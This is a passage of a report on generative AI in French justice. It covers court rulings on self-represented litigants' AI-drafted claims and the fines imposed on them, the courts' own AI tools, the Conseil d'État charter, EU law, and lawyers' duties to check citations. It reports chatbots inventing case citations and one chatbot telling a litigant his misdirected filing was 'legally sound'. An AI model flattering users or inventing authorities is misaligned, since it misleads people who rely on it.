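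France probably resembles the second country more than the United States. The publication calendar for civil judgments of the tribunaux judiciaires began only on 30 September 2025, less than three months before the Périgueux judgment. If one of those courts had made the same remark a year earlier, few people outside the case would have seen it. The French rulings of the winter of 2025 to 2026 may therefore mark when judges began to comment on these errors and readers could find the comments, rather than when avocats began to make them.

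The count also mixes very different filings. *Mata* counts as one case, although Charlotin lists ten fabricated judgments in it and many other entries have only one. Some of the errors in cases marked "implied" may be human. The total could also grow because people use AI more, judges are more alert or more readers send in cases, even if the tools are becoming more accurate.

To measure a rate of false citations, researchers would have to draw a random sample of a court's filings and check every citation, including those the judge never mentioned. People would have made some of the false citations without AI, so the researchers would also need to know which avocats had used it. They could not rely on the case files to find out, since most avocats who use AI do not tell their clients.

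## Rulings on filings that litigants wrote with AI

Case files rarely show whether an avocat used AI. It is sometimes obvious when litigants represent themselves, as when a man in Grenoble left his exchange with the chatbot in the document he sent to the tribunal. From December 2025 administrative courts commented on such filings, and during 2026 they began to fine some of the people who sent them. Where the reasons are known, the litigants lost because they chose the wrong court, left out a document or gave too few facts, not because of false citations.

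### Why the administrative courts saw them first

Morgan Lewis attributes this to the rules on representation. Article R. 431-2 of the Code de justice administrative requires an avocat for only some claims in a tribunal administratif, and people who act alone may not know the risks of AI tools. Someone contesting a parking ban or a refusal of housing support can file a chatbot's text without a lawyer reading it first.

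This cannot be the whole explanation, because people can also act alone in employment tribunals and many small civil cases. But administrative procedure is mostly written, so a litigant needs a full text with legal arguments, which chatbots are good at producing. Both Grenoble litigants also used Télérecours Citoyens, the administrative courts' online service for people without an avocat, where it is easy to paste in a chatbot's text.

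Under the open-data calendar, publication of decisions began more than three years earlier for the tribunaux administratifs than for the employment tribunals, so the public could see administrative judges' remarks on AI first.

### Grenoble, 3 December 2025

*Tribunal administratif, Grenoble, 3 Décembre 2025* (2025), the full text of order no. 2509827, concerns a man who left a cardboard box in front of full recycling bins in Saint-Cergues, in the Alps. The commune demanded 500 euros for illegal dumping, and he asked the court to annul the fine.

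The litigant argued that leaving one box beside full bins was not dumping and that the collection service was at fault. He also argued that the commune had not given him the ten days the law allows for comments, because he had never collected the registered letter announcing the procedure.

The rules required him to attach the mayor's decision, but he did not. On 21 October the tribunal asked him for it. He acknowledged the message the same day but never sent the decision, so the judge could not consider his challenge to it.

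The judge was still able to consider the rest, because the man had attached a payment notice dated 25 June and mentioned it in his requests. The judge therefore treated the claim as a challenge to that notice too. In the order, the judge attributed the confusion to the AI tool and described it as "totally unsuitable" for this use.

The remaining arguments failed. The man had made the same procedural point three times in different words, with "fanciful" case references. The point rested on a real and applicable article of the Environmental Code, but it could not succeed because he admitted he had not picked up the letter. His arguments about the box lacked the detail the judge needed to assess them. The order does not list the case references, so it is unclear whether he cited invented cases or gave wrong references for real ones.

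The man's use of AI did not change the result, and the judge did not penalise him for it. Citing real judgments instead of fictitious ones would not have helped, because he had not collected his letter or sent the decision.

### Grenoble, 9 December 2025

Six days later, the same chamber of the Tribunal administratif de Grenoble rejected the claim in which the litigant had left the chatbot's words (*Tribunal administratif, Grenoble, 9 Décembre 2025*, 2025, no. 2512468). The authorities had seized his dog in August 2024 and prosecuted him for neglecting it. He wanted the dog back, 9,000 euros in compensation, and the prosecution of the person whose report he considered false.

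The litigant addressed some of the documents to the public prosecutor but filed them with the tribunal administratif. The chatbot had told him that the text was "legally sound", but the judge said it was far from sound.

The judge worked out from the few papers attached that a criminal court had already acquitted the man on 10 November and ordered the return of the dog, then in the care of an association. The man may only have needed help enforcing that judgment, but he began a new case in the wrong court system. Only judicial courts can rule on acts that form part of criminal proceedings, including claims for compensation over them, so the tribunal had no jurisdiction.

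The tribunal rejected the claim twelve days after receiving it. Article R. 222-1 of the Code de justice administrative lets a judge sitting alone reject some hopeless claims by order, without a hearing. The judge can do this when the court clearly has no jurisdiction, when the claimant has not corrected a defect in time, or when the arguments are plainly too vague to assess.

### Rennes, January 2026

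The tribunal administratif de Rennes rejected two more claims for similar reasons, according to Morgan Lewis, which does not report what either litigant wanted. On 28 January 2026 the tribunal found that a claim "clearly" drafted with generative AI lacked the details a judge needs to assess it (no. 2506364). On 30 January it rejected another for lack of jurisdiction (no. 2600610). The second claim's case number shows that it was filed in 2026, so the case lasted less than a month.

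Morgan Lewis attributes the choice of court to a legal error by the AI. That is plausible, but people without a lawyer can easily make the same mistake without AI, since it is hard to tell which of the two court systems should hear a case. In both cases, a claim with the same defects would have failed even if the litigant had written it without AI. In March 2026, Morgan Lewis thought that judges were sometimes less strict with litigants who had no lawyer than with those who had a professional to check the law.

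### The fines

By early September 2026, at least one court had gone further and made a woman pay 500 euros for an abusive claim she had written with AI, according to Boursorama's *Impôts, amendes… Utiliser l’intelligence artificielle pour déposer un recours* (2026).

In late October the press reported two fines in Rennes. One was also of 500 euros, so it may be the case that Boursorama had reported. A Breton taxpayer had contested a tax reassessment from 2023, as Olcina (2026) explains in *Elle utilise l’IA pour contester ses impôts*. The tribunal gave three reasons for the fine:

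- She had already brought a similar claim and lost.
- She had not first complained to the tax office, which is compulsory in this type of dispute.
- Her arguments lacked "the most elementary details".

The judge mentioned AI only in passing, with the words *au demeurant* (incidentally). The woman said she had acted in good faith, had followed the tax office's written instructions and had not known of any debt until the notification.

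In the other Rennes case, a student challenged a university's refusal to admit her to a master's course, and she had to pay 750 euros. Boero (2026), in *Un juge croit reconnaître un texte rédigé avec Claude dans un recours*, reports that the judge took the long dashes, black bullet points and mixture of apostrophes in her claim as marks of an AI like Claude. These are weak signs, because word processors insert dashes and bullets automatically, and mixed apostrophes are evidence at most that someone pasted text from another source, possibly a template or a friend's email. The chatbot exchange in the dog case was much better evidence.

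The Tribunal administratif de Nice (2026) imposed the highest of these fines, 1,000 euros, on a man on 10 November 2026 (no. 2606929). The immigration office had refused him the support that asylum seekers can receive. After losing an urgent case over this, he asked the tribunal to check the "transparency" of the procedures at the office, the asylum court and two tribunaux administratifs, including the one in Nice. The judge could not consider the request because a claimant must challenge a particular decision.

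The man had sent documents on at least thirteen dates in six weeks. He kept sending them after 23 October, when the Conseil d'État rejected his appeal in the urgent case. The judge noted that he often went to court and that his "very confused" argument was typical of generative AI.

In Nice, unlike in Rennes, the remark about AI is part of the reasoning on abuse. It does not seem to have been decisive, because thirteen rounds of confused documents on a point already lost could be abusive whoever wrote them. But if judges come to treat an AI style as a sign of abuse, they will sometimes be wrong about whether a person or AI wrote the text.

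### Whom a court can fine

Article R. 741-12 of the Code de justice administrative, as the Nice order quotes it, allows a judge to fine "the author" of a claim up to 10,000 euros if the judge considers the claim abusive. The author is the person who brings the case, not an avocat who drafted the claim or the public body on the other side. When litigants represent themselves, the person fined is also the person who used the AI tool.

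The fine dates from 1956. In an answer to a member of parliament, published by the Assemblée nationale, the government said the fine was meant to deter people who go to court only to delay matters or for the sake of litigating. A decree of November 2016 raised the ceiling from 3,000 to 10,000 euros, according to AP-HP. The member of parliament called the article unworthy of a state governed by law and wanted the government to abolish it or return to 3,000 euros, which he thought was already a lot for an individual.

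Someone who trusts a chatbot and files a hopeless claim in good faith is not abusing the court process or trying to delay anything. The best justification for fining the Rennes taxpayer and the man in Nice is that both filed again after a court had rejected a claim from them. The judge did not fine the two Grenoble litigants, whose claims were just as poor.

The fines were 5% to 10% of the maximum, but they can still be heavy, particularly for a man whose case was about being refused basic support. According to the same government answer, a higher court can fully review a finding of abuse. But an appeal to a cour administrative d'appel normally requires an avocat (lawyer), so a person who went to court alone to save money may need to hire one to contest the fine.

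Article 32-1 of the Code de procédure civile is the equivalent rule in the judicial courts. A person who brings a case abusively, or only to cause delay, risks a fine of up to 10,000 euros, and the opponent can also ask for damages. None of the AI cases above involved this article.

### The rise in claims

The fines came while the tribunaux administratifs were receiving far more claims than before. The figures for 2022 and 2025 come from the Conseil d’État's activity report for 2025. Those for 2023 and the latest twelve months come from a September 2026 speech quoted in Landot Avocats' *Flot, croissant, de contentieux administratifs* (2026). The 2024 figure is calculated from the 20% rise reported for 2025.

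| Period | New claims in the tribunaux administratifs | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 240,000 | |
| 2023 | 257,000 | +7% |
| 2024 | about 278,000 | +8% |
| 2025 | over 334,000 | +20% |
| Twelve months to September 2026 | 370,000 | +20% |

Urgent claims grew even faster, from 47,000 in 2022 to 73,000 in 2025. Marc Guillaume, the vice-president who heads the Conseil d'État, expects the total to reach half a million within a few years.

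Many people blame AI for part of this rise. In comments that Olcina quotes, the Rennes tribunal mentioned the rise alongside an "increasingly uninhibited" use of AI to generate claims. Landot Avocats, a public law firm, says that AI is adding to the flow of cases but gives no data. The press has taken up the idea, for example in Atlantico's *Liberté, égalité ChatGPT* (2026), which discusses a "tsunami" of cases.

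The timing is consistent with AI contributing to the growth, which was modest in 2023 and 2024 and jumped in 2025. In a Viavoice survey in March 2025, half of French adults said they used AI. But many other things changed in those years. In the 2025 activity report, Didier-Roland Tabuteau, Guillaume's predecessor, attributed the growth to people's trust in the administrative judge, late decisions by understaffed public offices on matters such as authorisations, and increasingly complicated law. He discussed AI only after these, and mainly as a future problem. He expected more claims, longer and needlessly dense ones, and invented precedents that would add to judges' work "in the coming years".

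A better test would compare claims from people acting alone with claims from avocats, because the total alone cannot show whether chatbots are driving the rise. If they are, the first group should have grown much faster, especially in disputes where an avocat is not compulsory. The tribunals know who has an avocat, so they could publish these figures. In the latest year claims rose by 20% in the tribunals and 14% at the Conseil d'État. This gap is weak evidence that chatbots are the cause, because the Conseil d'État mostly reviews cases that other courts have already decided, and a delay would produce the same gap.

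Counting the filings that judges identify as AI-written would not show how many claims AI has added either. Judges probably miss the good ones and may wrongly suspect some that people wrote themselves. Even a correct count would not show how many of these litigants would have gone to court anyway and written a poor claim without AI. For now, the evidence that AI has increased the number of claims is the impression of judges and lawyers who read them every day. That impression deserves some weight, but nobody can calculate from it what share of the 94,000 extra claims between 2022 and 2025 is due to AI.

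### Help for people without a lawyer

There is a good case that chatbots help people who cannot afford an avocat. The man with the cardboard box was fighting over 500 euros, and an avocat could easily have cost him more than that. Legal aid covers some people on low incomes, but not everyone who cannot afford a lawyer. Without a chatbot, many people in this position must either write a legal document without knowing how or give up.

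A rise in claims may therefore be partly good, because some of the new claimants may have valid complaints that they would once have dropped. Tabuteau welcomed the rise as a sign that people know they can turn to an independent judge to have their rights respected.

The published rulings mostly show AI's failures, so they cannot settle whether chatbots help people who go to court without a lawyer. A judge who receives a clear claim with the right documents has no reason to mention AI, even if a chatbot wrote the whole claim. Nobody has measured whether these litigants win more often in French courts with a chatbot than without one.

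The Rennes tribunal pointed out the main danger, which is that a claim written by AI looks convincing to many litigants because it uses legal vocabulary and seems well organised. Lawyers often find such claims "hollow" and full of misleading references. A person who writes a bad letter knows it is bad and may ask for help, but a person with a fluent eight-page document may not, particularly if the chatbot has praised it, as in the dog case.

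Chatbots may be more useful for help with procedure than for writing the filing itself. A claimant could ask which court handles the dispute, which papers to attach, whether a complaint to the authority must come first, and what a letter from the tribunal means. Each question relates to a mistake in one of the cases above. The answers can be wrong too, but a claimant can check them in the Conseil d'État's free leaflets, which is much easier than checking an argument about case law. The claimant can then set out the facts in plain words, which the judges in Grenoble and Rennes complained were missing.

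### The cost to courts and opponents

Courts still have to spend time on hopeless claims. In the cardboard box case, the tribunal had to write to the claimant, wait for an answer, reduce three versions of one argument to a single point and work out which decision he meant to challenge. In the dog case, the judge had to reconstruct a criminal trial from a few loose papers.

Length makes this worse, and chatbots make long filings easy to produce. According to the Québec law firm Lavery, the Régie du bâtiment du Québec, the province's building regulator, had to go through a 191-page submission with many references that did not exist. The author eventually admitted using ChatGPT, and the official in charge complained of the extra work.

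Québec's rental tribunal was more lenient with a landlord who had relied on ChatGPT "translations" of the Civil Code that distorted its meaning. He lost, but the tribunal accepted that he had acted in good faith and did not find his claim abusive.

The burden on opponents depends on how quickly the court acts. The order in the cardboard box case mentions no defence from the commune, which may have spent nothing on it. When a weak claim does not qualify for quick rejection, the public body has to answer each argument and look up the judgments it cites. In civil cases, the opponent may be a tenant or a former employee who pays an avocat by the hour to do this. A fine does not repay them because it goes to the State.

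Other claimants also wait longer and perhaps get less attention. Guillaume plans to adjust the balance between panels of judges, judges sitting alone and rejections by order. Landot Avocats expects this to mean more rejections by order and more judges sitting alone. A sound but clumsily written claim would then be more likely to fail at the sorting stage. Guillaume's plan also includes AI tools for the courts, for which the Conseil d'État has set aside six million euros, according to franceinfo's *Face à l'explosion des contentieux administratifs*.

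## Generative AI inside French courts

The courts that receive these filings have begun to use generative AI. The Ministry of Justice has given staff in the judicial courts a general assistant for drafting, summarising and translating. The administrative courts let their staff use outside tools under written rules while the Conseil d'État prepares its own assistant. The Cour de cassation has run AI tools since 2019, but the ones in daily use mask and sort documents and do not answer legal questions. Most of the evidence on quality consists of success rates for those older tools or opinions from people who tried newer ones.

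### The Cour de cassation's own tools

In May 2024 the heads of the Cour de cassation set up a working group of magistrats, registry staff and data scientists to look for uses of AI, and the court published the group's findings in April 2025 (Cour de cassation, 2025). The group could draw on some experience, because the court has a laboratory with ten technical staff and has built three AI tools in-house.

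The first tool, from 2019, masks names, addresses and other identifying details before judgments go online. It was trained on rulings marked up by hand by a team of annotators, which now has twenty people. Another program flags judgments where the masking is doubtful so that a person can reread them.

The second, from 2020, assigns civil appeals to chambers. Until then, legal staff read the appellant's written argument and chose among nearly 200 subject codes. One data scientist worked with the court's magistrats to build the replacement in two months, but fitting it into the case-management system took a year. It succeeds more than 90% of the time. The data were unusually good because lawyers write these arguments to a set pattern and staff had sorted tens of thousands of them over fifteen years.

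The third, called Divergences, is still in development. The court started it with researchers from Inria, the national institute for digital science, to find rulings in which its chambers interpret the same law differently. One part assigns subject headings to each ruling and succeeded 75% of the time. Another uses those headings to match related rulings and succeeded 35% of the time.

These rates measure different things, so comparing them directly would be unfair, but the software did best at sorting documents with a fixed form and worst at matching related rulings, the task closest to legal research. The court reports good recent results in matching and summarising rulings but gives no new figure. The model does better on recent rulings, which give fuller reasons.

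### The uses the court ranked

The working group asked the court's magistrats and registry staff what they needed, then scored each idea on thirteen criteria, from respect for fundamental rights to running costs. One idea was to automate certificates confirming that nobody has appealed against a judgment. The registry receives 20 to 30 requests for these a day. The group gave the idea 3 for efficiency and 0 for quality, and thought software able to read the attached documents would cost far too much.

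| The group's view | Uses |
|---|---|
| Simple, useful and fairly cheap | Marking the structure of documents and the statutes and rulings they cite; checking drafts against the court's writing rules; search by meaning |
| Harder, but worth the investment | Finding related appeals and relevant precedents; retrieval-augmented generation or a chatbot for the court's databases; detecting conflicting rulings |
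| Promising, with serious ethical, legal and technical problems | Help with drafting, based on earlier cases; drafting in long series of similar disputes |

Marking citations, the use most directly relevant to false citations, is in the cheapest group. The working group presents it as groundwork for other tools, but software that extracts every reference from a filing could also look each one up in the court's database and list those with no match. That would expose invented citations and many wrong references before a judge spent time on them.

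The chatbot could also serve the public. Self-represented litigants who used it to search Judilibre would at least start from real judgments.

The group left out tools that suggest how to decide a case. The court's judges are specialists and had not asked for any, and the group thought such tools would raise major ethical and legal questions in a court of last resort.

The group did not compare commercial products either, because it could not arrange the few days of testing by the court's lawyers that a proper comparison would have taken. It nevertheless wanted the court to be able to subscribe to every publisher's AI tools, so that its judges would not have poorer documentation than some law firms. The group would not allow information from case documents to be entered into a product until the product's security had been analysed.

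### The Ministry of Justice's plan

The ministry's plan came two months later from a group under Haffide Boulakras, deputy director of the national school for judges and prosecutors. It had three months and collected about sixty possible uses from courts, prisons and youth services. The result, the Ministère de la Justice's *L'IA au service de la justice*, makes ten proposals and spreads them over three phases:

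- In 2025, a secure assistant for all the ministry's staff, potentially 91,000 people, and licences for commercial legal research tools.
- In 2026 and 2027, specialised tools for twelve priority uses.
- From 2028, hosting entirely on the ministry's own machines, and a yearly public report on the effects of AI.

Seven of the twelve priority uses are for judges and their staff working on cases. In civil cases, the software would extract facts such as the first missed payment on a consumer loan and fill in a judgment template. It would also summarise the parties' submissions, prepare the account of the dispute and suggest blocks of reasoning from case law. In criminal cases, it would summarise the file and point out where statements agree or conflict. Another tool would transcribe hearings and interviews, and a court clerk would check the text.

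Unofficial use added to the urgency. The Boulakras group reported that some people in the justice system were using consumer chatbots for work and said this could no longer be ignored. Seven months earlier, the main magistrats' union had told senators that it knew of no members doing so. The Boulakras group wanted a safe alternative because a judge who pastes a file into a consumer chatbot sends it to servers that American authorities may be able to access.

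The group also had civil and criminal magistrats test several commercial tools on legal research, summaries and information extraction. More than 60% of the testers said they would use the tools "fairly often", which shows demand but not accuracy.

Despite this welcome, the group advised the ministry to buy judges commercial tools only for legal research. Most products ran on foreign, often American, servers, or used proprietary models whose suppliers could not always rule out reusing the data. None could obtain SecNumCloud, the French state's security certificate for cloud services. Legal research questions do not have to include case documents, and only the publishers can offer their own commentary.

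### Mon Assistant Justice

The ministry ran a few months behind this calendar. In December 2025, the Ministère de la Justice's *Création d'une direction de programme dédiée à l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) announced a new directorate for AI and a first trial of an assistant, which had begun the week before. The ministry deployed the resulting assistant, Mon Assistant Justice, on 12 May 2026. The Ministère de la Justice's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), which announced the deployment, lists its functions as drafting, summarising, translating and generating ideas.

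The State itself supplies Mon Assistant Justice. The Ministère de la Justice's press release of 1 June, *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), describes it as a version of the assistant that all ministries share. DINUM, the government's digital directorate, tested the shared assistant with 10,000 licences between December 2025 and June 2026, according to DITP (2026), the directorate for public service reform. DITP worked on the evaluation with DINUM, social scientists, the Ministry of Justice and the economic and finance ministries. The Ministry of Justice therefore deployed its own version about a month before the trial ended.

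The evaluators set out to measure how staff perceived the assistant, how they used it and what effect it had. For a court, the assistant's error rate on French law and case files matters more, and a user survey cannot measure it.

Legal research is not among the four functions, but a judge may still ask the assistant to find a ruling. Unless the ministry has connected the assistant to a collection of judgments, the answer will come from the model's training data and may include invented citations.

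Some courts have also tried AI tools themselves. Before the Boulakras group reported, the cour d'appel de Paris began a pilot with DINUM to use the State's AI tools to speed up work on large groups of similar cases. In June 2026 the Ministry of Justice brought together its departments, the top courts and others for a first "Choose Vendôme" meeting on AI (Ministère de la Justice, *Intelligence artificielle au service de la Justice*, 2026).

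### The Conseil d'État's charter

The administrative courts began by setting rules for AI. The Conseil d'État's charter of December 2025 sets out how judges and staff may use it at every level of these courts, including the national asylum court. The rules cover both public chatbots and legal publishers' assistants. The Conseil d'État decided not to block outside tools on work computers, and presents this as a sign of trust in its staff.

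The broadest rule bars staff from using AI to interpret a statute or ruling, establish or assess facts, apply a rule to a case, carry out legal reasoning or propose an outcome. Taken literally, it would limit a legal database assistant to little more than finding documents, because almost any answer written in sentences involves interpreting a rule.

In an example from the Conseil d'État, someone who asks an AI tool for the case law on a subject must first check that the rulings exist and that the tool has correctly stated what they decided. They must then check that it has not missed the most important ruling and has ranked the others properly. The Conseil d'État finds that tools fairly often give a ruling by its Section, one of its senior formations, the same weight as a ruling by a single chamber or a lower court's decision on particular facts.

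Finding a ruling that the tool has left out takes the most work because it requires a separate search, whereas the user can check a cited ruling by following a link. The charter requires staff to be able to verify every piece of information by some other means, so a careful judge will still do a good part of the research.

Judges and staff may use AI text in their notes and drafts, but they are responsible for any errors. The charter gives the example of a rapporteur, the judge who prepares a case for the others, copying an AI-written overview of the case law into a note. The rapporteur is solely responsible if the overview omits the decisive ruling or misinterprets a ruling.

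The charter also asks staff to think about a question or research it another way before they use AI. People find it hard to move away from a first proposal, especially when it looks finished and their job is only to check it. The wording of a request also matters, because AI tools tend to give the answer a leading question suggests.

Confidentiality restricts judges even more. Staff may give an outside tool only public information, which produces the following results:

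| Task with an outside tool | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Summarise or translate a public document | Yes |
| Find the amendment that introduced a provision into a law | Yes, then check |
| Search for case law on a subject | Yes, then check each ruling and look for missing ones |
| Summarise a party's submissions, or compare two versions of them | No |
| Find one document in a file of several hundred pages | No |
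| Compare the medical reports in a hospital liability case | No |
| Correct the spelling in a draft judgment | No |

A draft can identify the parties even after someone has removed their names, which helps justify the ban on using generative AI to correct spelling. Under these rules, a judge with a suspicious filing cannot upload it and ask which citations are false, but can still look up each public ruling in a legal database.

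### The Conseil d'État's programme

Nine months after the charter, Guillaume announced the six-million-euro programme, which gives AI a much larger role. The Conseil d'État's *Rentrée 2026* (2026) lists secure servers, a modernised system for handling claims, an enriched database, improved legal research resources and an AI assistant for the administrative courts. The courts will also test AI functions that help with analysing claims, examining legal arguments and drafting. Guillaume wants all this in place by the end of 2027.

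Running a model on the courts' own servers may change judges' work the most. The confidentiality rule keeps case files out of outside tools, which also prevents judges from relying on those tools' summaries. A model on the courts' servers can read the whole file, which removes this unintended safeguard.

Part of the programme is also hard to reconcile with the charter. In December 2025 the Conseil d'État stated that none of its projects involved interpreting facts or law. It promised to build only tools for preparatory tasks, which could not affect the outcome of a case. A tool that corrects the layout of a judgment fits this promise, but one that examines the parties' legal arguments does not fit easily. The charter is presented as a first version and leaves room for more precise rules on in-house tools, which the tests give the Conseil d'État a reason to write.

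### What the law forbids

Article 47 of the French data protection law of 6 January 1978 bars courts from basing a judgment that assesses a person's behaviour on automated processing of personal data meant to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. A criminal court could not, for example, base a sentence on a program's score for the risk of reoffending. The article does not cover using a program to summarise a building dispute.

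The GDPR goes further in one respect by giving people the right not to be subject to a decision based exclusively on automated processing if it has legal effects for them. A judge's signature matters because a decision that a person has reviewed is no longer exclusively automated. Both rules target machines that take the judge's place, and they don't deal well with a judge who signs an AI draft after a quick glance.

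The EU's AI Act of June 2024 regulates the tools themselves. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they help judicial authorities research and interpret facts or law and apply the law to a particular case. Courts may still use these systems, but the systems must meet requirements such as human control, reliability, transparency and security. The Act also states that the final decision must remain a human activity. As adopted, the Act applies the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for this category, so the original date may have changed.

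Both top courts expect to stay mostly outside the Act's high-risk category. The category has several exceptions, including one for narrow procedural tasks such as masking names. The Cour de cassation's working group considered these exceptions numerous and fairly broad, and thought most judicial uses would probably fall outside the category. The Conseil d'État rules out high-risk systems and appears to count help with legal research as a narrow procedural task.

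That reading fits a search engine that returns a list of rulings much better than an assistant that answers in prose, because the assistant's answer explains what the law means. The Boulakras group was more cautious and complained that the lack of precise definitions left courts unsure of their duties. It designed a decision tree for project leaders that includes the question of how close the tool comes to the judicial decision.

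Data protection law requires the ministry to define a precise purpose before it processes personal data. This is difficult in practice for a general assistant, which people use for purposes nobody has listed in advance. No rule allows the ministry to train a model on all its case files. The Boulakras group wanted Parliament to amend the 1978 data protection law and allow supervised trials with real data.

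The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) adopted an ethical charter on AI in courts in December 2018. The charter has five principles: respect for fundamental rights, non-discrimination, quality and security, transparency, and control by the user. The Cour de cassation group still treats it as a reference, although it predates ChatGPT by four years. The Boulakras group points out that the charter provides for no sanctions and no effective supervision.

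### Drafts and summaries nobody checks

The main danger in a court is that a summary will leave something out. A summary of the dismissed employee's submissions could omit her harassment complaint, just as a reworded search could. The software would then suggest the usual reasoning on the damages cap. The draft would look correct, and the judge would have to read the original submissions to see that the cap may not apply.

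The employee might notice that the judgment does not answer her argument, and appeal on that ground. She would have trouble showing that software caused the omission, because judges deliberate in secret and the Conseil d'État's promise to tell people about AI use covers letters and certificates, not judgments.

False citations could spread in the same way. If an avocat cites a ruling that does not exist, a summary of the filing may repeat the citation in neutral prose, without the context that made it suspect. Software that checked the citations first would remove much of this risk.

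The divorce-payment experiment at the national school for judges and prosecutors gives some evidence that an algorithm's estimate can influence judges without their realising it. Judges may respond differently to a summary of facts than to a numerical estimate, though. The experiment also tested only participants who had the full file, and a judge who relies on a summary alone has less information with which to correct it.

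Researchers could easily test this directly by giving judges files from closed cases, some with an AI summary and some without, and counting the arguments each judge missed. They could also plant an omission in some summaries and see how many judges noticed it. The Boulakras group proposed a dashboard for 2026 and 2027 to track time saved, quality and use. Time and use are easy to record, but measuring quality means paying someone to reread the files.

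### Caseload, independence and reasoning

Supporters of generative AI in the courts first cite the caseload. The tribunaux administratifs gave 15% more judgments in the year to September 2026, but new claims grew even faster, and Guillaume does not believe effort alone can close the gap. The Cour de cassation group describes an unprecedented shortage of resources in the judicial courts. It also argues that AI could improve quality. Nobody can search hundreds of thousands of judgments by hand for conflicting interpretations, and software that finds them would help the court treat similar cases alike.

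How much time AI saves a judge depends on how much of the file the judge still reads. Staff at the Ministry of the Armed Forces, where 35,000 people use an in-house assistant, estimated that it saved them 50% to 70% of their time on office work, depending on the task. A judge who reads the whole file to check an AI summary saves little time, and relying on the summary without reading the file delegates part of the judge's job to the AI.

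The conflict between saving time and checking the software's output is weaker for some tasks. If software sends a case to the wrong chamber, the case is delayed, but the chamber can correct the error. Software that finds a medical report among 800 pages saves time, and the judge still reads the report itself. Summaries and suggested reasoning can save more time, but only if judges leave some of the original documents unread.

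One objection is that the assistant could weaken judicial independence, because judges in the judicial courts receive it from a ministry, part of the executive. Whoever chooses the model, its instructions and the suggested blocks of reasoning could shape the wording of thousands of judgments without giving any judge an order. There is no sign that the ministry intends this, but good intentions are a weak safeguard. The Cour de cassation group therefore wants courts to directly control where their systems run, and an independent ethics committee for tools that judges use.

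The Boulakras group proposed an observatory attached to the minister that would steer the AI strategy and monitor its ethics, so it would have to criticise its own programme. The ministry describes the observatory it set up in June 2026 as independent. Its value to judges will depend on whether it can publish criticism or stop a project.

The other objection is that AI may make legal reasoning poorer. The Cour de cassation group, which favours AI, warns that case law could stop evolving because the software builds its answers from past decisions. The group also doubts that a model should ever balance competing values. CEPEJ says in its 2018 charter that machine learning finds correlations between past cases and their outcomes, and that these cannot show whether an outcome is legally correct.

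The damages cap shows how this could happen. While tribunals were still divided over it, a tool that suggested the most common reasoning would have favoured whichever side had more judgments in its database. A busy judge has a practical reason to use a ready-made paragraph, and judges who disagree with it would have to write their own.

The Cour de cassation group says AI should give only occasional help, always at the magistrat's request and under the magistrat's control. The Conseil d'État has also promised to remain able to do every task without AI. To keep that promise, judges would have to go on preparing some files without any AI help, even as the number of claims rises.

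## Duties to check and liability for errors

Judges and court staff are responsible for any AI text they copy into their notes and drafts. Avocats are responsible for theirs too, under professional duties that long predate generative AI. Since the autumn of 2025, several professional bodies have published texts on what those duties require of an avocat who uses the technology.

### The duties in the national rules

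The Conseil national des barreaux (CNB) adopts and amends the national rules of conduct for avocats, currently the *Règlement Intérieur National de la profession d’avocat (RIN)* (2026). Article 1.3 requires avocats to show their clients competence, dedication, diligence and prudence. Under article 1.4, breaching any of the profession's principles is a fault that can lead to a disciplinary sanction. The RIN has no article on AI, and its two amendments of 2026 concern sustainability reporting and the contracts of associates.

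An avocat who leaves a citation unchecked can breach several of these duties at once. Competence requires knowing that the tool can invent a judgment, diligence requires looking the judgment up, and prudence requires not relying on it until then.

Article 1.3 describes these duties as owed to clients, so they do not directly protect a judge or an opponent who searches for a ruling that does not exist. The article also requires probity and loyalty without limiting them to clients, which makes those principles a firmer basis for a duty to the court.

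### Four texts on AI

On 24 October 2025, the Conseil consultatif conjoint de déontologie de la relation magistrats-avocats, a joint ethics council, issued an opinion for magistrats and avocats, *Intelligence artificielle générative et vigilance déontologique* (2025). The same month, the Paris bar (Barreau de Paris) published a white paper, *Livre blanc sur l’Intelligence Artificielle* (2025), which contains a guide that the bar's governing council had approved by vote.

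Two more texts followed in April 2026. One is the ethics guide of the Conseil national des barreaux (CNB), *La déontologie et l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), which its general assembly had adopted in March. The other, dated 2 April, is the *Recommandations du collège de déontologie des avocats au Conseil d’Etat* (2026), written by the Collège de déontologie des avocats au Conseil d’Etat et à la Cour de cassation for the small bar that works before the two top courts.

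| Text | Checking | Telling the client | Telling the court | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint council | Check accuracy; no use without critical rereading | Warn people about putting personal data into open tools | No duty; regular exchanges between courts and bars | How the tools work, and the ethics of using them |
| Barreau de Paris | Check every result, including the judgments cited, and whether the tool is up to date | No specific rule | No specific rule | The avocat and everyone in the firm |
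| CNB | Reread, check and validate before any use | The avocat decides, with three exceptions | No duty | Before use; free online course |
| Collège de déontologie | Always check; keep control of the drafting | Tell the client about the use of personal data from the file | No general duty for now | Avocats and their staff |

All four require the avocat to check. The joint council bases the duty to check references on competence, and adds that an avocat must be able to explain to a client or a court any reasoning that AI helped to produce. An avocat who has confirmed that a ruling exists but cannot say why it applies would not meet that requirement.

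The CNB also bars avocats from using generative AI to advise on subjects they do not know well enough. A tax specialist who asks a chatbot about employee dismissal is unlikely to notice when the answer rests on repealed law.

The texts differ most on duties to clients. Under the CNB guide, an avocat must get the client's consent before using the client's data to train the firm's own AI system, and must make clear when a chatbot is answering clients' questions. The guide is inconsistent about a client who asks how the avocat works. Its main text calls it "pertinent" to tell that client about AI use, while its summary makes it an obligation. Avocats would be wise to follow the summary, since lying to a client about AI use would breach the duty of loyalty anyway.

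The CNB offers avocats a free online course of twelve modules, set up with Lefebvre Dalloz Compétences. The course may well be good, but Lefebvre Dalloz also sells the AI tool GenIA-L, so it has little incentive to dwell on how often such tools fail.

### Which texts bind

The RIN and the code of ethics that the government issued by decree in June 2023 bind every avocat. Avocats before the top courts have their own code. None of the four AI texts is binding in the same way. The joint council is advisory and presents its list as a minimum that the professions share, while the Collège issues recommendations. The Barreau de Paris separates the existing rules, which all its avocats must follow, from its own advice, which each firm can add to.

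The texts will probably still carry weight. A disciplinary panel deciding what a prudent avocat would have done can point to four professional bodies that all expect AI output to be checked. An avocat who filed an invented citation in 2023 could plausibly plead ignorance of the risk, but hardly anyone could do so after April 2026.

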